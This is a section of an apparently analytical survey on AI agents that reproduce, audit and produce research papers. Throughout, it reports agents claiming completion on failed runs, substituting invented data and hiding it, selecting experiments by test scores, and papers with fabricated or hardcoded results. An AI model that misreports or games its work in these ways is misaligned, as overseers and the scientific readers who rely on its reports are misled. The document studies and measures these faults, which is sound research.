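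Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a broader finding that points the same way. *FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) tests agents on scientific workflows in which they analyse data and must deliver a specified set of files. In 75.5% of failed runs, the agent still ended with a message saying that the work was complete. This figure covers only the runs in Claude Code, one of the three scaffolds tested, although the team used that scaffold with ten models from different developers.

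The survey reports the finding accurately, but readers could easily infer too much from it. The tasks are not reproductions of papers, and a run fails unless it meets the full standard for completion, so an agent could do most of the work and still fail. The grades also depend partly on an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which assesses the qualitative requirements, according to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report by the same team. Completing a reproduction also doesn't necessarily mean confirming the result, because an agent can do the work properly and report that the result did not hold up.

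Given this figure, a message of completion is almost no evidence that a run succeeded. Even if every successful run ended with one, such messages would be only about 1.3 times as common after a success as after a failure. The organisers of a large reproduction campaign on ICML 2026 papers likewise told their LLM judge not to trust any agent's assessment of itself.

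## Mass reproduction campaigns on published papers

Benchmarks mostly use papers whose results someone has already reproduced, so researchers know what a successful agent should find. They don't know this for a newly published paper. In the summer of 2026, people used coding agents to examine about a third of the papers accepted at ICML. They found errors that authors and reviewers had missed, but they also reported some errors that did not exist.

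### What participants had to publish

The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Its organisers were Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss papers. Anyone could give an accepted paper to a coding agent, which had to test the paper's major claims and publish a logbook of its work.

In Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers instructed agents to read the paper, list its major claims, and pass the list to a script that made a logbook page for each one. The agents were then to test the claims using the authors' code, or write their own if none had been released. The challenge's headline totals therefore combine computational reproducibility with reimplementation.

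The agent ran its experiments through a tool that recorded each command, its output and how long it took. The logbook opened with a summary of the outcome and a table comparing the hardware, computing time and cost with those of a full replication. The agent also had to upload its scripts, data and logs so that other people could repeat the work.

The instructions gave a score of 0.841 against a reported 0.843 as an example of a match, but left the agent to decide how large a gap was acceptable. Salunkhe and colleagues, by contrast, fixed RECLAIM's targets and thresholds before any agent started.

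An automated judge then checked the published logbooks. According to Hugging Face, the claims the judge verified appeared on a public leaderboard, and several people could attempt the same paper. Participants competed for $4,000 in computing credit for the best reproductions.

### How the rules shaped the submissions

Participants had little money for large experiments. The organisers offered $20 in computing credit to the first 750 people who asked, and Hugging Face had allocated all of it by 17 July, two days after the start. A total of 1,221 people took part.

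When the real experiment was unavailable or infeasible, the instructions allowed a toy test, such as a much smaller experiment or one on artificial data. The agent had to label the test as a toy, explain why it was necessary, and not present it as a full reproduction. For example, a toy test might train the bird classifier on 500 photographs. An accuracy of 60% would be poor evidence about the reported 79.4%, because the original team used far more photographs.

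Toy-scale tests still earned points in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, where one participant, JIghomena, counted one point for each claim tested at toy scale and two for each verified claim. The paper JIghomena was testing proposes a way for language models to process long texts in segments. JIghomena gave ten maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, an unmodified commercial model, which solved three. This could not test the paper's method, because the model did not use it. In the logbook, JIghomena justified the choice by what most of the conference's language-model papers claim, which suggests a plan to use the same test on many papers. JIghomena expected two points for the test, though the judge may not have agreed.

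Other participants looked for papers they could test properly on a small budget. Tang published several reproductions that needed only an ordinary processor, including one of a mathematical result that matched to the limits of the computer's precision. Tang also tested five benchmark papers that required running existing models but no training. These choices were sensible for someone with little computing power, but if many participants chose this way, papers that depend on long training runs would be under-represented among the 2,226 they examined.

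A falsification could take very little work, however many points it earned. In *Falsification logbook*, a participant declared six claims of *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2026) false without running a language model. The agent took a few seconds to compare the claims with the paper's own tables and figures. One claim was that scores on a group of tasks fell by 45% as a measure of difficulty rose from 3 to 9. By the participant's arithmetic, the drop was 26 percentage points, or 35%. If that is right, the paper needs a correction, but the scores still fell a long way as the tasks got harder. Another objection was that a group described as having three tasks had four. A count of falsified claims that treats such slips the same as a broken theorem is a poor measure of how many papers are wrong in substance.

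A small test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the paper. One participant's collection on Hugging Face concerns a paper on a method for matching views of the same place taken from different positions. The verdict was that one of the paper's claims "does not reproduce at reduced scale", which leaves open whether the claim holds at full scale.

### What the organisers reported

Abubakar Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (August 2026) that participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, about three per paper. ICML accepted more than 6,500 papers, according to Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026).

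| Outcome | Papers | Share of those examined |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 | 11% |

These categories overlap, since a paper can have one claim that holds up and another that does not. Many of the remaining results were inconclusive, either because the authors had not released what the agent needed or because the agent tested the claim only on a small scale.

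The 51% is the share of papers with at least one verified claim, not the share of claims verified. Abid reports 35,908 extracted claims, about 16 for each paper examined, or between five and six each if the count covers every accepted paper. If a paper has six claims and an agent has an 11% chance of verifying each one independently, the chance of verifying at least one is 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. The true rate per claim was probably higher, because an agent that gets a paper's code working can often test several claims with it, but most claims could still have gone unverified.

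The 242 papers on which teams reached conflicting verdicts show how much a verdict can depend on who ran the check. If the organisers counted these papers among the 23% with a falsified or contested claim, teams disagreed on almost half of that group. One team may have used the full dataset while another used a sample, or one agent may have made a mistake. A journal that commissioned a single re-run of such a paper would not know that a second might reverse the verdict.

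Abid's list of confirmed problems includes an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler symbols that programmers add so that texts of different lengths take up the same space in memory. For example, a program might have to label the words of an eight-word sentence padded with 12 fillers. If it gets six of the words and all the fillers right, its accuracy is 75% on the words but 90% overall. Rerunning the authors' code would give 90% every time, so an agent would have to read the code or write its own evaluation to notice the problem.

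In another confirmed case, a paper's theory and code used different loss functions, the quantities that training is meant to reduce. A proof about one loss function may not apply to a model trained with another, even if the model's reported accuracy is correct.

In a third confirmed problem, counterexamples appeared only after a long time, so short experiments had missed them. Toy tests are especially likely to miss them because they are usually short, and an agent that stopped early could have verified the claim in good faith. The organisers also confirmed a flaw in a theorem about robustness, which is roughly a method's ability to cope with disturbances. The authors they contacted had confirmed several findings and begun making corrections.

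Some accusations proved wrong when people examined them. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes one that the organisers withdrew. A reproduction had appeared to show that a paper's result was wrong, but the agent had compared running times in different units. It could have run every experiment correctly and still reached a false conclusion.

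### A lower rate for the conference's top papers

SAI Labs examined the 168 ICML 2026 papers chosen for oral presentation. These are all the oral papers listed in papers.cool's *ICML.2026*, so the sample does not depend on what participants found interesting or cheap to reproduce. The results, as reported in Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, look much worse than those of the open challenge. Agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded its materials, reran experiments where they could and compared the results. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 (37%) and more than 80% of claims in eight (9%).

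The choice of claims explains part of the difference. The open challenge's 51% counts papers with at least one verified claim, whereas the 37% counts papers with at least three. Three claims are 60% of the claims in a paper with five, but 15% in a paper with 20. To pass the 80% threshold, a paper must exceed it, so a paper with five claims passes only if the agent reproduces all of them.

Requiring five testable claims also removed 76 papers. Some were probably theoretical, since the list of orals includes papers whose main contributions are proofs. The remaining papers presumably relied more on experiments, and a paper's fifth claim may need a different dataset or a larger model than its first. RECLAIM avoids this by testing only the cheapest experiment that supports the central claim. A paper could therefore pass RECLAIM and still be among SAI Labs' failures.

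Agents' successes seem to cluster in particular papers, as one would expect if the main obstacle were getting a paper's code and data to work at all. If every paper had exactly five claims and agents had the same independent chance of reproducing each one, a chance of about 43% would produce the 34 papers with at least three successes. But it would produce only one or two papers with all five, the only way to exceed 80%, and agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in eight papers. The news report does not separate claims that agents tested and could not reproduce from claims they never managed to test, so the low rate is not evidence that most of these papers' claims are false.

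### Counting errors without an answer key

Mass reproduction campaigns show how agents handle papers that nobody has prepared for them, which benchmarks do not measure. The campaigns can also uncover previously unknown errors. On a benchmark, an agent cannot get credit for finding such an error and may even be marked wrong if the finding contradicts the answer key.

A campaign cannot measure its own error rate by itself. Suppose 2,226 papers each have six claims, all true. If the agents and the judge wrongly declare 4% of the claims false, about 22% of the papers will still have at least one "falsified" claim, because 1 − 0.96⁶ ≈ 0.22. This is close to the challenge's 23%. The confirmed errors prove that some accusations were correct, but the total is not enough to determine how many.

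Failed checks are particularly hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues used an agent to check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers before their publication at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Each paper's authors first stated which results their code should reproduce and what might prevent it, such as private data or a very long running time. Of the 133 checks, 85 did not succeed, but for 68 of those the agent found no reason to ask the authors for anything. It found reason to ask about three of the 48 results it had reproduced. If the organisers had treated every unsuccessful check as a fault in the paper, they would have made 85 complaints about those checks instead of 17.

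Human reviewers approved 20 of the agent's complaints, concerning ten papers, and eventually closed all 20 after the authors replied or changed their materials. This worked partly because the conference would not publish a paper with an unresolved issue, which gave authors a strong reason to answer. Participants in the ICML challenge had no such leverage because the conference had already accepted the papers.

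Another way to estimate false alarms is to have people check a sample of the findings. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues chose 100 papers at random and used an agent to compare each paper's claims with its code. After a second, adversarial pass to remove weak findings, 609 discrepancies remained in the 87 papers whose code the system could retrieve. Eleven machine-learning researchers then examined 120 findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial. This is good evidence that most of the discrepancies were real, although many concerned incomplete code and don't necessarily mean that a result is wrong. The check also doesn't measure how many errors the agent missed, because the total is unknown.

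Human reproduction campaigns also lack an answer key, and their success rates vary just as widely with the materials. Brodeur and 375 co-authors (2026) reproduced more than 85% of the claims in 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. The rate was lower in psychology. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that teams fully reproduced 58.2% of articles when they started from the authors' final dataset but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The articles were the same, so the gap comes from cleaning the data and deciding what to exclude. A low rate in an agent campaign may likewise reflect missing materials more than bad research or weak agents.

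### The audit of Saez and Zucman

A false accusation does more harm when the research bears on a political decision. In late October 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen publicised an AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, two Berkeley economists who have published influential estimates of the growing share of income and wealth held by the richest Americans. Californians were about to vote on Proposition 40, which drew on the pair's research. NPR's *Two economists studied California's billionaire tax. They reached wildly different conclusions* (2026) describes the measure as America's first wealth tax aimed at billionaires.

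According to a summary in the newsletter of Roger Pielke, who writes about science policy, the audit found 147 serious problems, of which 53 were major defects and 94 were major contested choices. It judged none severe enough to overturn the core result of any paper. It found that the direction of the main results generally survives, but that "headline magnitudes often do not". This is a substantial allegation, because a forecast of wealth tax revenue depends on how much wealth there is to tax.

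Accounts differ on who carried out the audit. Pielke attributes it to one or more anonymous auditors, but according to *Proposición 40*, a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, Cowen said he asked an AI to do it.

Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before the vote. According to El Espectador, he also replied that many of the supposed errors were methodological choices, and that other economists had debated the papers and later research had improved on them, as normally happens in science. The audit partly supports him, since it classed almost two-thirds of the serious problems as contested choices. That leaves 53 alleged defects, which people would have to examine one by one. The timing may be a reason to suspect the auditors' motives, but it doesn't affect whether those allegations are true.

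Pielke's own work shows how a discrepancy can arise without an error. With Claude Code, he repeated a 1999 study in which he and a colleague had found that hurricanes did more damage in the United States in La Niña years than in El Niño years (the cool and warm phases of a Pacific climate cycle). He used a newer temperature record, a newer method of adjusting the damage figures, and a threshold of 0.5°C instead of 0.4°C for classifying a year. The number of El Niño years fell from 22 to 20, but the finding held. An automated audit could list the old threshold as a problem, although both thresholds are defensible.

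The auditors put the full audit on a public website but did not release the code or data behind it. Readers can compare each allegation with the paper it concerns, but they cannot rerun the auditors' calculations. Pielke, who says he has no stake in the dispute, argues that replications must also be replicable. The ICML challenge met this standard better, because its rules required participants to publish their commands and output. The same openness would help whichever side is right, Saez and Zucman or their critics.

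Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, used AI to assess the audit and argued that it was biased. His assessment needs checking as much as the audit does, so it does not settle the individual allegations.

The number of problems an audit finds is not much of a guide to the quality of the research. El Espectador reports that the audit of Saez and Zucman's work listed more than 2,000 errors, or about 15 per paper. *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times, describes a similar exercise by Refine, a company that verifies research. Refine checked 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, using several AI models and a brief human check for serious errors. It flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error. The two exercises show that an AI audit can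 produce a long list of complaints about almost any body of economic research, but they used different methods and definitions, so they don't show that Saez and Zucman are more careful than their peers.

A long list may still omit the errors that matter most. The economist Alexis Akira Toda tested several AI models, including Refine's, on four published economic theory papers with errors he had helped identify or correct. No model found a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract quoted in *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-founded. Four theory papers are a small sample, and much of Saez and Zucman's work is statistical, where agents can check calculations against data.

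Californians rejected Proposition 40, with 53% voting against it. It is unknown whether the audit changed any votes, but other economists had only six days to work through 147 allegations.

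## Controlled experiments on AI-scientist systems

Researchers who study AI-scientist systems can design the research task so that a particular fault will be detectable, whereas someone auditing a published paper doesn't know in advance what is wrong with it. In 2025 a team at Carnegie Mellon University tested two prominent systems this way. Both tended to favour experiments that had scored well on the test data, a fault that is hard to spot in a finished paper. A 2026 study gave newer models real research questions and found no selective reporting in their logs, but reviewers still rejected the papers.

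### From idea to manuscript

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two systems released that year, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2. Each starts from a written task, such as raising accuracy on a set of maths questions, and can produce a complete paper without further help.

Agent Laboratory surveys the literature, writes a plan, prepares the data, runs experiments, interprets the results, and then drafts and revises a report. Its developers meant it as an assistant, so a person can comment at any stage but doesn't have to. After each experiment, the system scores the run from 0 to 1 based on the plan, the code and the results, then builds on the highest-scoring run.

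AI Scientist-v2 first writes an "idea file" that proposes experiments. It then tries several versions of an experiment, each with its own plan, code and results, picks the most promising one and develops further versions from it. The original AI Scientist, from 2024, relied on code templates that people supplied. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report from *Nature*, the developers at Sakana AI in Tokyo published results from an upgraded version in March 2026.

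If such a system worked on the bird problem, it might train dozens of classifiers and write a paper about one of them. It would decide which photographs to test on, how to measure success and which classifier to report, and the paper might not mention the alternatives. Luo and colleagues looked for four faults in these decisions: choosing easy test datasets, letting test data leak into training, reporting whichever measure looks best, and post-hoc selection, which means running several experiments and reporting the best one without saying so.

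The team invented a puzzle, because the language models inside the systems might have been trained on good answers to a familiar problem. The system receives strings of coloured shapes labelled "accept" or "reject" and has to develop a program that learns the hidden rule. A rule might accept a string only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The systems ran on their default language models, except that AI Scientist-v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini for coding instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic was retiring. The results therefore apply to models from 2025 or earlier.

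### Choosing among 20 datasets

To test for the first fault, the team made 20 datasets from versions of the puzzle that ranged from easy to extremely hard, and told each system to choose four for its experiments. The team gave the systems only a random five-letter name for each dataset and the best accuracy that earlier methods had supposedly reached on it. These accuracies were higher for the easier datasets. As a control, the team repeated the test without the accuracies. If a system had favored easy datasets, its preference should then disappear because it could no longer identify them.

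AI Scientist-v2 fitted this pattern. It chose datasets from the easiest of five difficulty groups 47.1% of the time when it was given the accuracies and 18.0% of the time when it was not. Choosing at random would give 20%. These figures cover only the ideas that named datasets, about a third of the 1,000 that the system generated in each condition.

In the runs where it made a choice, Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list 82.4% of the time with the accuracies and 79.6% without them. Because the team shuffled the list for every run, these picks were effectively a random sample and did not inflate the results. A real list might start with the most popular datasets, in which case the same habit could introduce a bias.

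The result for AI Scientist-v2 is not clear evidence that it chose datasets to make its results look good. The prompt told the systems to justify their choice partly by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which could have encouraged a favourable selection. A high earlier score also leaves less room for improvement, so choosing hard datasets might have been a better way to claim a large advance.

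### Scoring 100% when the limit was 80%

To detect leakage, the team corrupted some of the test answers. Suppose someone secretly mislabels 20% of the bird photographs in a test set at random. A classifier that identifies every bird correctly will score 80%, because its answers won't match the wrong labels. It could score much higher only if it had learned the wrong labels from the test set.

Luo and colleagues flipped either 20% or 30% of the labels, so the highest honest score was 80% or 70%. In half the runs, they corrupted only the test data and the validation data (examples set aside for comparing versions of a method). In the other half, they corrupted the training data too. They did not tell the systems about the corruption.

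Each system completed 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, scoring 71.0% against a limit of 70%. AI Scientist-v2 exceeded it five times. One of these scores was only 80.3% against a limit of 80%, but the other four should have been impossible. Two were 100% against a limit of 80%, and the other two were 97.5% and 100% against a limit of 70%.

In these runs the systems got their scores by testing their methods on a small part of the dataset or on data they had made up, not through leakage. The papers did not always disclose this. Luck on a small sample can put a method a point above the limit, which may explain the 71.0%, but it cannot explain the perfect scores. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the chance that even 100 randomly chosen examples contain no wrong label is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. AI Scientist-v2 had almost certainly scored 100% on clean data it had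 made up itself. Rerunning its code on that data would probably give 100% again.

The corrupted labels did not expose every substitution. Another Agent Laboratory run also used invented data but scored 66.0%, below the limit. The system justified the switch in its logs as a way to speed up training but did not mention it in the paper.

The test is also a weak check for leakage in Agent Laboratory. Seven of that system's 20 runs scored below 55%, where guessing would give about 50%. If a leak had raised one of those scores from 50% to 60%, the score would still have been well below the limit. Most of AI Scientist-v2's scores were close to the limit, so even a modest leak would probably have shown.

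### Two ways to measure success

The third experiment needed two equally good measures that could disagree, so the team invented them. One is shape-weighted accuracy:

Shape-weighted accuracy = Σ(Cᵢ × rᵢ) / ΣCᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the number of different shapes in string i, and rᵢ is 1 if the program classifies the string correctly and 0 otherwise. A program that gets a four-shape string right and a one-shape string wrong scores 4/5, or 80%, although its ordinary accuracy is 50%. Colour-weighted accuracy counts different colours instead of shapes.

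In half of the runs, the team mislabelled 30% of the test strings that contained all four shapes, which lowers shape-weighted accuracy more than colour-weighted accuracy. In the other half, they did the same with colours. This made the two measures differ by three to five points for a simple reference program. The team also varied which measure the prompt named first. A system that chose the measure to make its results look better would report the higher one, whichever the prompt named first.

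Agent Laboratory's choice of measures to report depended on which came first. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only shape in all 20 runs, although shape was the less flattering measure in ten of them. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 runs and only shape in three. Shape was the more flattering measure in those three runs, which is consistent with choosing the measure that looks better, but they are outnumbered by the ten in which it reported only the less flattering one. AI Scientist-v2 reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs and neither in 16, using alternatives such as the F1 score instead.

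Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that the choices were arbitrary rather than dishonest. They criticise AI Scientist-v2 for replacing the two measures it was given, but it was told to use measures "like" those two, so the replacements did not clearly break its instructions. Arbitrary choices still make a paper harder to compare with earlier work.

### Picking the run with the best test score

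Machine-learning researchers are supposed to choose between versions of a method by their validation scores and use the test data only once, at the end. Both systems broke this rule by design, because the component that ranks experiments could see the test scores. The team wanted to know whether that component used them.

The researchers used 20 projects per system. They took five experiments from each project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, and had the system choose the best one as a control. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and had the system choose again. A system that ignored the test scores would make the same choices as before.

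| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices, ten for each project. Choices within a project are not fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from 200 separate projects, but the changes are far too large to be chance. AI Scientist-v2 may have been more strongly affected because it compares all five experiments at once, while Agent Laboratory scores them separately.

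This is the strongest of the four results, although it concerns one step in the process, not finished papers. It does not measure how much the selection inflates a published accuracy, which depends partly on how many runs the system chooses from. The fault looks fairly easy to fix, since developers could hide the test scores until the system has made its choice.

### What the logs reveal

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a checker could spot the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the systems' own work, so the team planted them, for example by adding the test data to the training data and editing the logs to match. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the projects first from the paper alone and then from the paper, the code and the trace logs. The trace logs record everything a system ran, including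 experiments the paper leaves out.

| Fault | Caught from paper alone | False alarms from paper alone | Caught with code and logs | False alarms with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

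The checker was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the code and logs. The team always supplied the code and logs together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

A false-alarm rate of 30% is still too high for the checker to decide anything by itself. If ten papers in 100 had a fault, it would flag about eight of them but also 27 of the 90 sound papers, so roughly three in four flags would be false. It could help an editor decide which papers a person should examine first. Newer models might well do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although real faults may leave less evidence than planted ones.

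Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit the complete logs and all the generated code for any paper from an AI-scientist system. They also want developers to release the same records and test their own systems for the four faults. The logs need to be complete because releasing only the winning experiment's code would hide post-hoc selection entirely. Journals would also need some assurance that nobody had edited the logs, which RECLAIM's audit lacks too.

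### Two unpublished research questions

The CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) tested newer models on real research questions instead of coloured shapes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, so an agent could not look up the answers. One question was whether developers can measure and control a chatbot's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data has changed.

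The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and web access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the alarm paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). The alarm paper's reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

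The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty GPU machines. Their literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who also noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own. Problems arose later, and Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes in the logs.

The agents had poor judgement about what publishable research requires, and they rejected good ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. The system's built-in reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. When one outside reviewing tool rated the early drafts more favourably, both agents gave its assessment too much weight.

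They were also bad at abandoning dead ends. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and neither agent fundamentally changed direction later. The fourth failure was poor awareness of time and money. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents spent $1,130 and $1,235, and one agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline. Finally, the agents gradually lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

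To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Most of the problems recurred. The team judged that the experiments were again too small and that the paper made no new contribution. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It improved on the earlier attempts in one respect, by finding and using a dataset in which the change had happened naturally.

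Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They were co-authors of the CRUX study and might have preferred their own approach. The study discloses that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The scores were so low that reviewer bias probably does not explain the rejections, but the scaffold may explain some of the failures. Huxiu reports that outside experts thought the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would fix some of the problems. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

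### What four earlier attempts add

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts at the research company Lossfunk to turn an idea into a finished paper using AI models from 2025. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and evaluation, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, in Claude Code, for the experiments and writing. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper about the limits of a method for detecting attempts to trick chatbots. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors, accepted that paper and 47 of the 253 other submissions.

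Trehan and Chopra list six failure modes, three of which closely match the CRUX findings. Their agents forgot earlier decisions as a project grew, lacked practical knowledge of the field, and had weak "scientific taste", meaning a poor sense of which experiments are worth running. In one case, the agents tested a new idea even though their version of the standard method performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless. RECLAIM's agents often made a similar mistake by rebuilding a method without checking it.

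The other three look different in the newer study. Lossfunk's agents kept using outdated software they remembered from training, even when told not to. They also replaced difficult methods with simpler ones when the code ran slowly, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. The CRUX agents overcame almost every technical obstacle but simplified the research question. Lossfunk's agents declared success when an experiment had plainly failed, and in drafts they called their work "the first ever paper" on a subject. The CRUX agents hedged so heavily that one reviewer struggled to work out what they had found.

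Better models may explain some of this change, and so may the instructions. The CRUX team told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and the agent caught all five cases in which a helper had invented or misrepresented a result. Neither study ran a controlled comparison. Lossfunk tried each idea only once or twice, and people decided when to stop most of the failed experiments.

### Which faults persist in newer models

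The CRUX study did not repeat Luo and colleagues' experiments, but its logs provide some evidence about the same faults in 2026 models, most clearly about post-hoc selection. Seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand expected the agents to cherry-pick results. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a stronger case. The agents reported negative results and dropped attractive claims that failed. One reviewer complained that the results seemed to come from "post hoc choices", though an agent can make choices late and still disclose everything it ran.

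This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment with reversed test scores, because nobody controlled what the agents saw. Other recent work also suggests that honest reporting is far from universal. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine frontier agents write 135 follow-ups to scientific papers. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

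Poor choices of data and measures persisted in the CRUX papers, although the agents were open about them. The personality agent tested five hand-picked traits, which its own AI reviewer called "the friendliest possible case". Its measures were also weak. For example, it trained a model on text full of cheerful words, then counted such words in the model's output to judge whether it had become more cheerful. The study had no equivalent of the corrupted labels, so it provides little evidence about data leakage.

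It is less clear how long the weakness in judgement will last. Owen (2026) also concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also cite analyses in which AI already has better taste in experiments than human experts. If judgement can improve in one part of research and lag in another, two rejected papers are not enough to predict what the next systems will get wrong.

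## Audits of finished AI-written papers

Reading an AI system's logs by hand is slow. The CRUX team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs from its study of two research questions, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Auditors who want to cover a hundred or more papers therefore use agents to check them. One such audit of 144 AI-written papers found that about a fifth of the reported results conflicted with the papers' own code, data or logs.

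### How FabScore checks a number

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure behind that audit, in which a coding agent checks a paper's results one at a time.

The agent first lists the paper's claims. It treats every number in the tables, every figure, and any other measured result in the results section as a separate claim. From the bird paper, it would list the 79.4% and the earlier method's 77.0%. It would leave out the number of training rounds, which the team chose rather than measured, and any sentence that merely called the improvement large.

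The agent then reads the code and any saved output, and can sometimes settle a claim without running anything. If the log shows 79.4% and the code does what the paper describes, the agent can verify the claim, but if the log shows 74%, it has found a conflict. To verify a figure, the agent has to find the data behind the figure or produce it again, because someone could have put a finished image in the folder by hand.

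For the remaining claims, the agent runs the relevant part of the code on a server with one powerful GPU. If a file that the code needs is missing, the agent must first try to recreate it with the project's own scripts. Each claim ends up with one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the saved output or a new run supports the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper |
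| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper |
| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from the one the code produced |
| No code files | The agent can find no relevant code |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant code exists, but it does not settle the question |

Claims with either of the last two verdicts count as unverifiable, so missing code alone never counts as fabrication. If a claim has several faults, a data fault takes priority over an experiment fault, and an experiment fault over a result fault.

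A verified claim can still be misleading. The verdict may rest on a saved log whose results nobody has reproduced. The check could also miss results chosen for reporting after the outcomes were known, because the reported number would still match its log.

### Fabrication without intent

FabScore counts any mismatch between a paper and its code, data or logs as fabrication, even an unintentional one caused by a programming mistake.

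Chen and colleagues give an example of data fabrication from Agents4Science, the conference for AI-written research. One submission reported that its method for spotting anomalies in changing networks improved on earlier methods by 15–30% on real datasets. Its code listed the scores as constants instead of running the comparison, and a comment mentioned creating synthetic data for demonstration. Hardcoding the scores would also count as experiment fabrication, but the data label takes priority when both apply.

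In a case of experiment fabrication, another submission reported a success rate of 85.5% ± 4.5% for a method called BiCA. The paper defined this rate as the share of attempts that reached a goal within a step limit, but the evaluation script only added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85. Anyone who reran the script would probably get a figure near 85% and might think they had confirmed the result.

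The AI-scientist system FARS fabricated a result in one of its papers. The paper reported a change of about 10 percentage points in a detection rate, but the project's results file recorded a change of 2.2 points.

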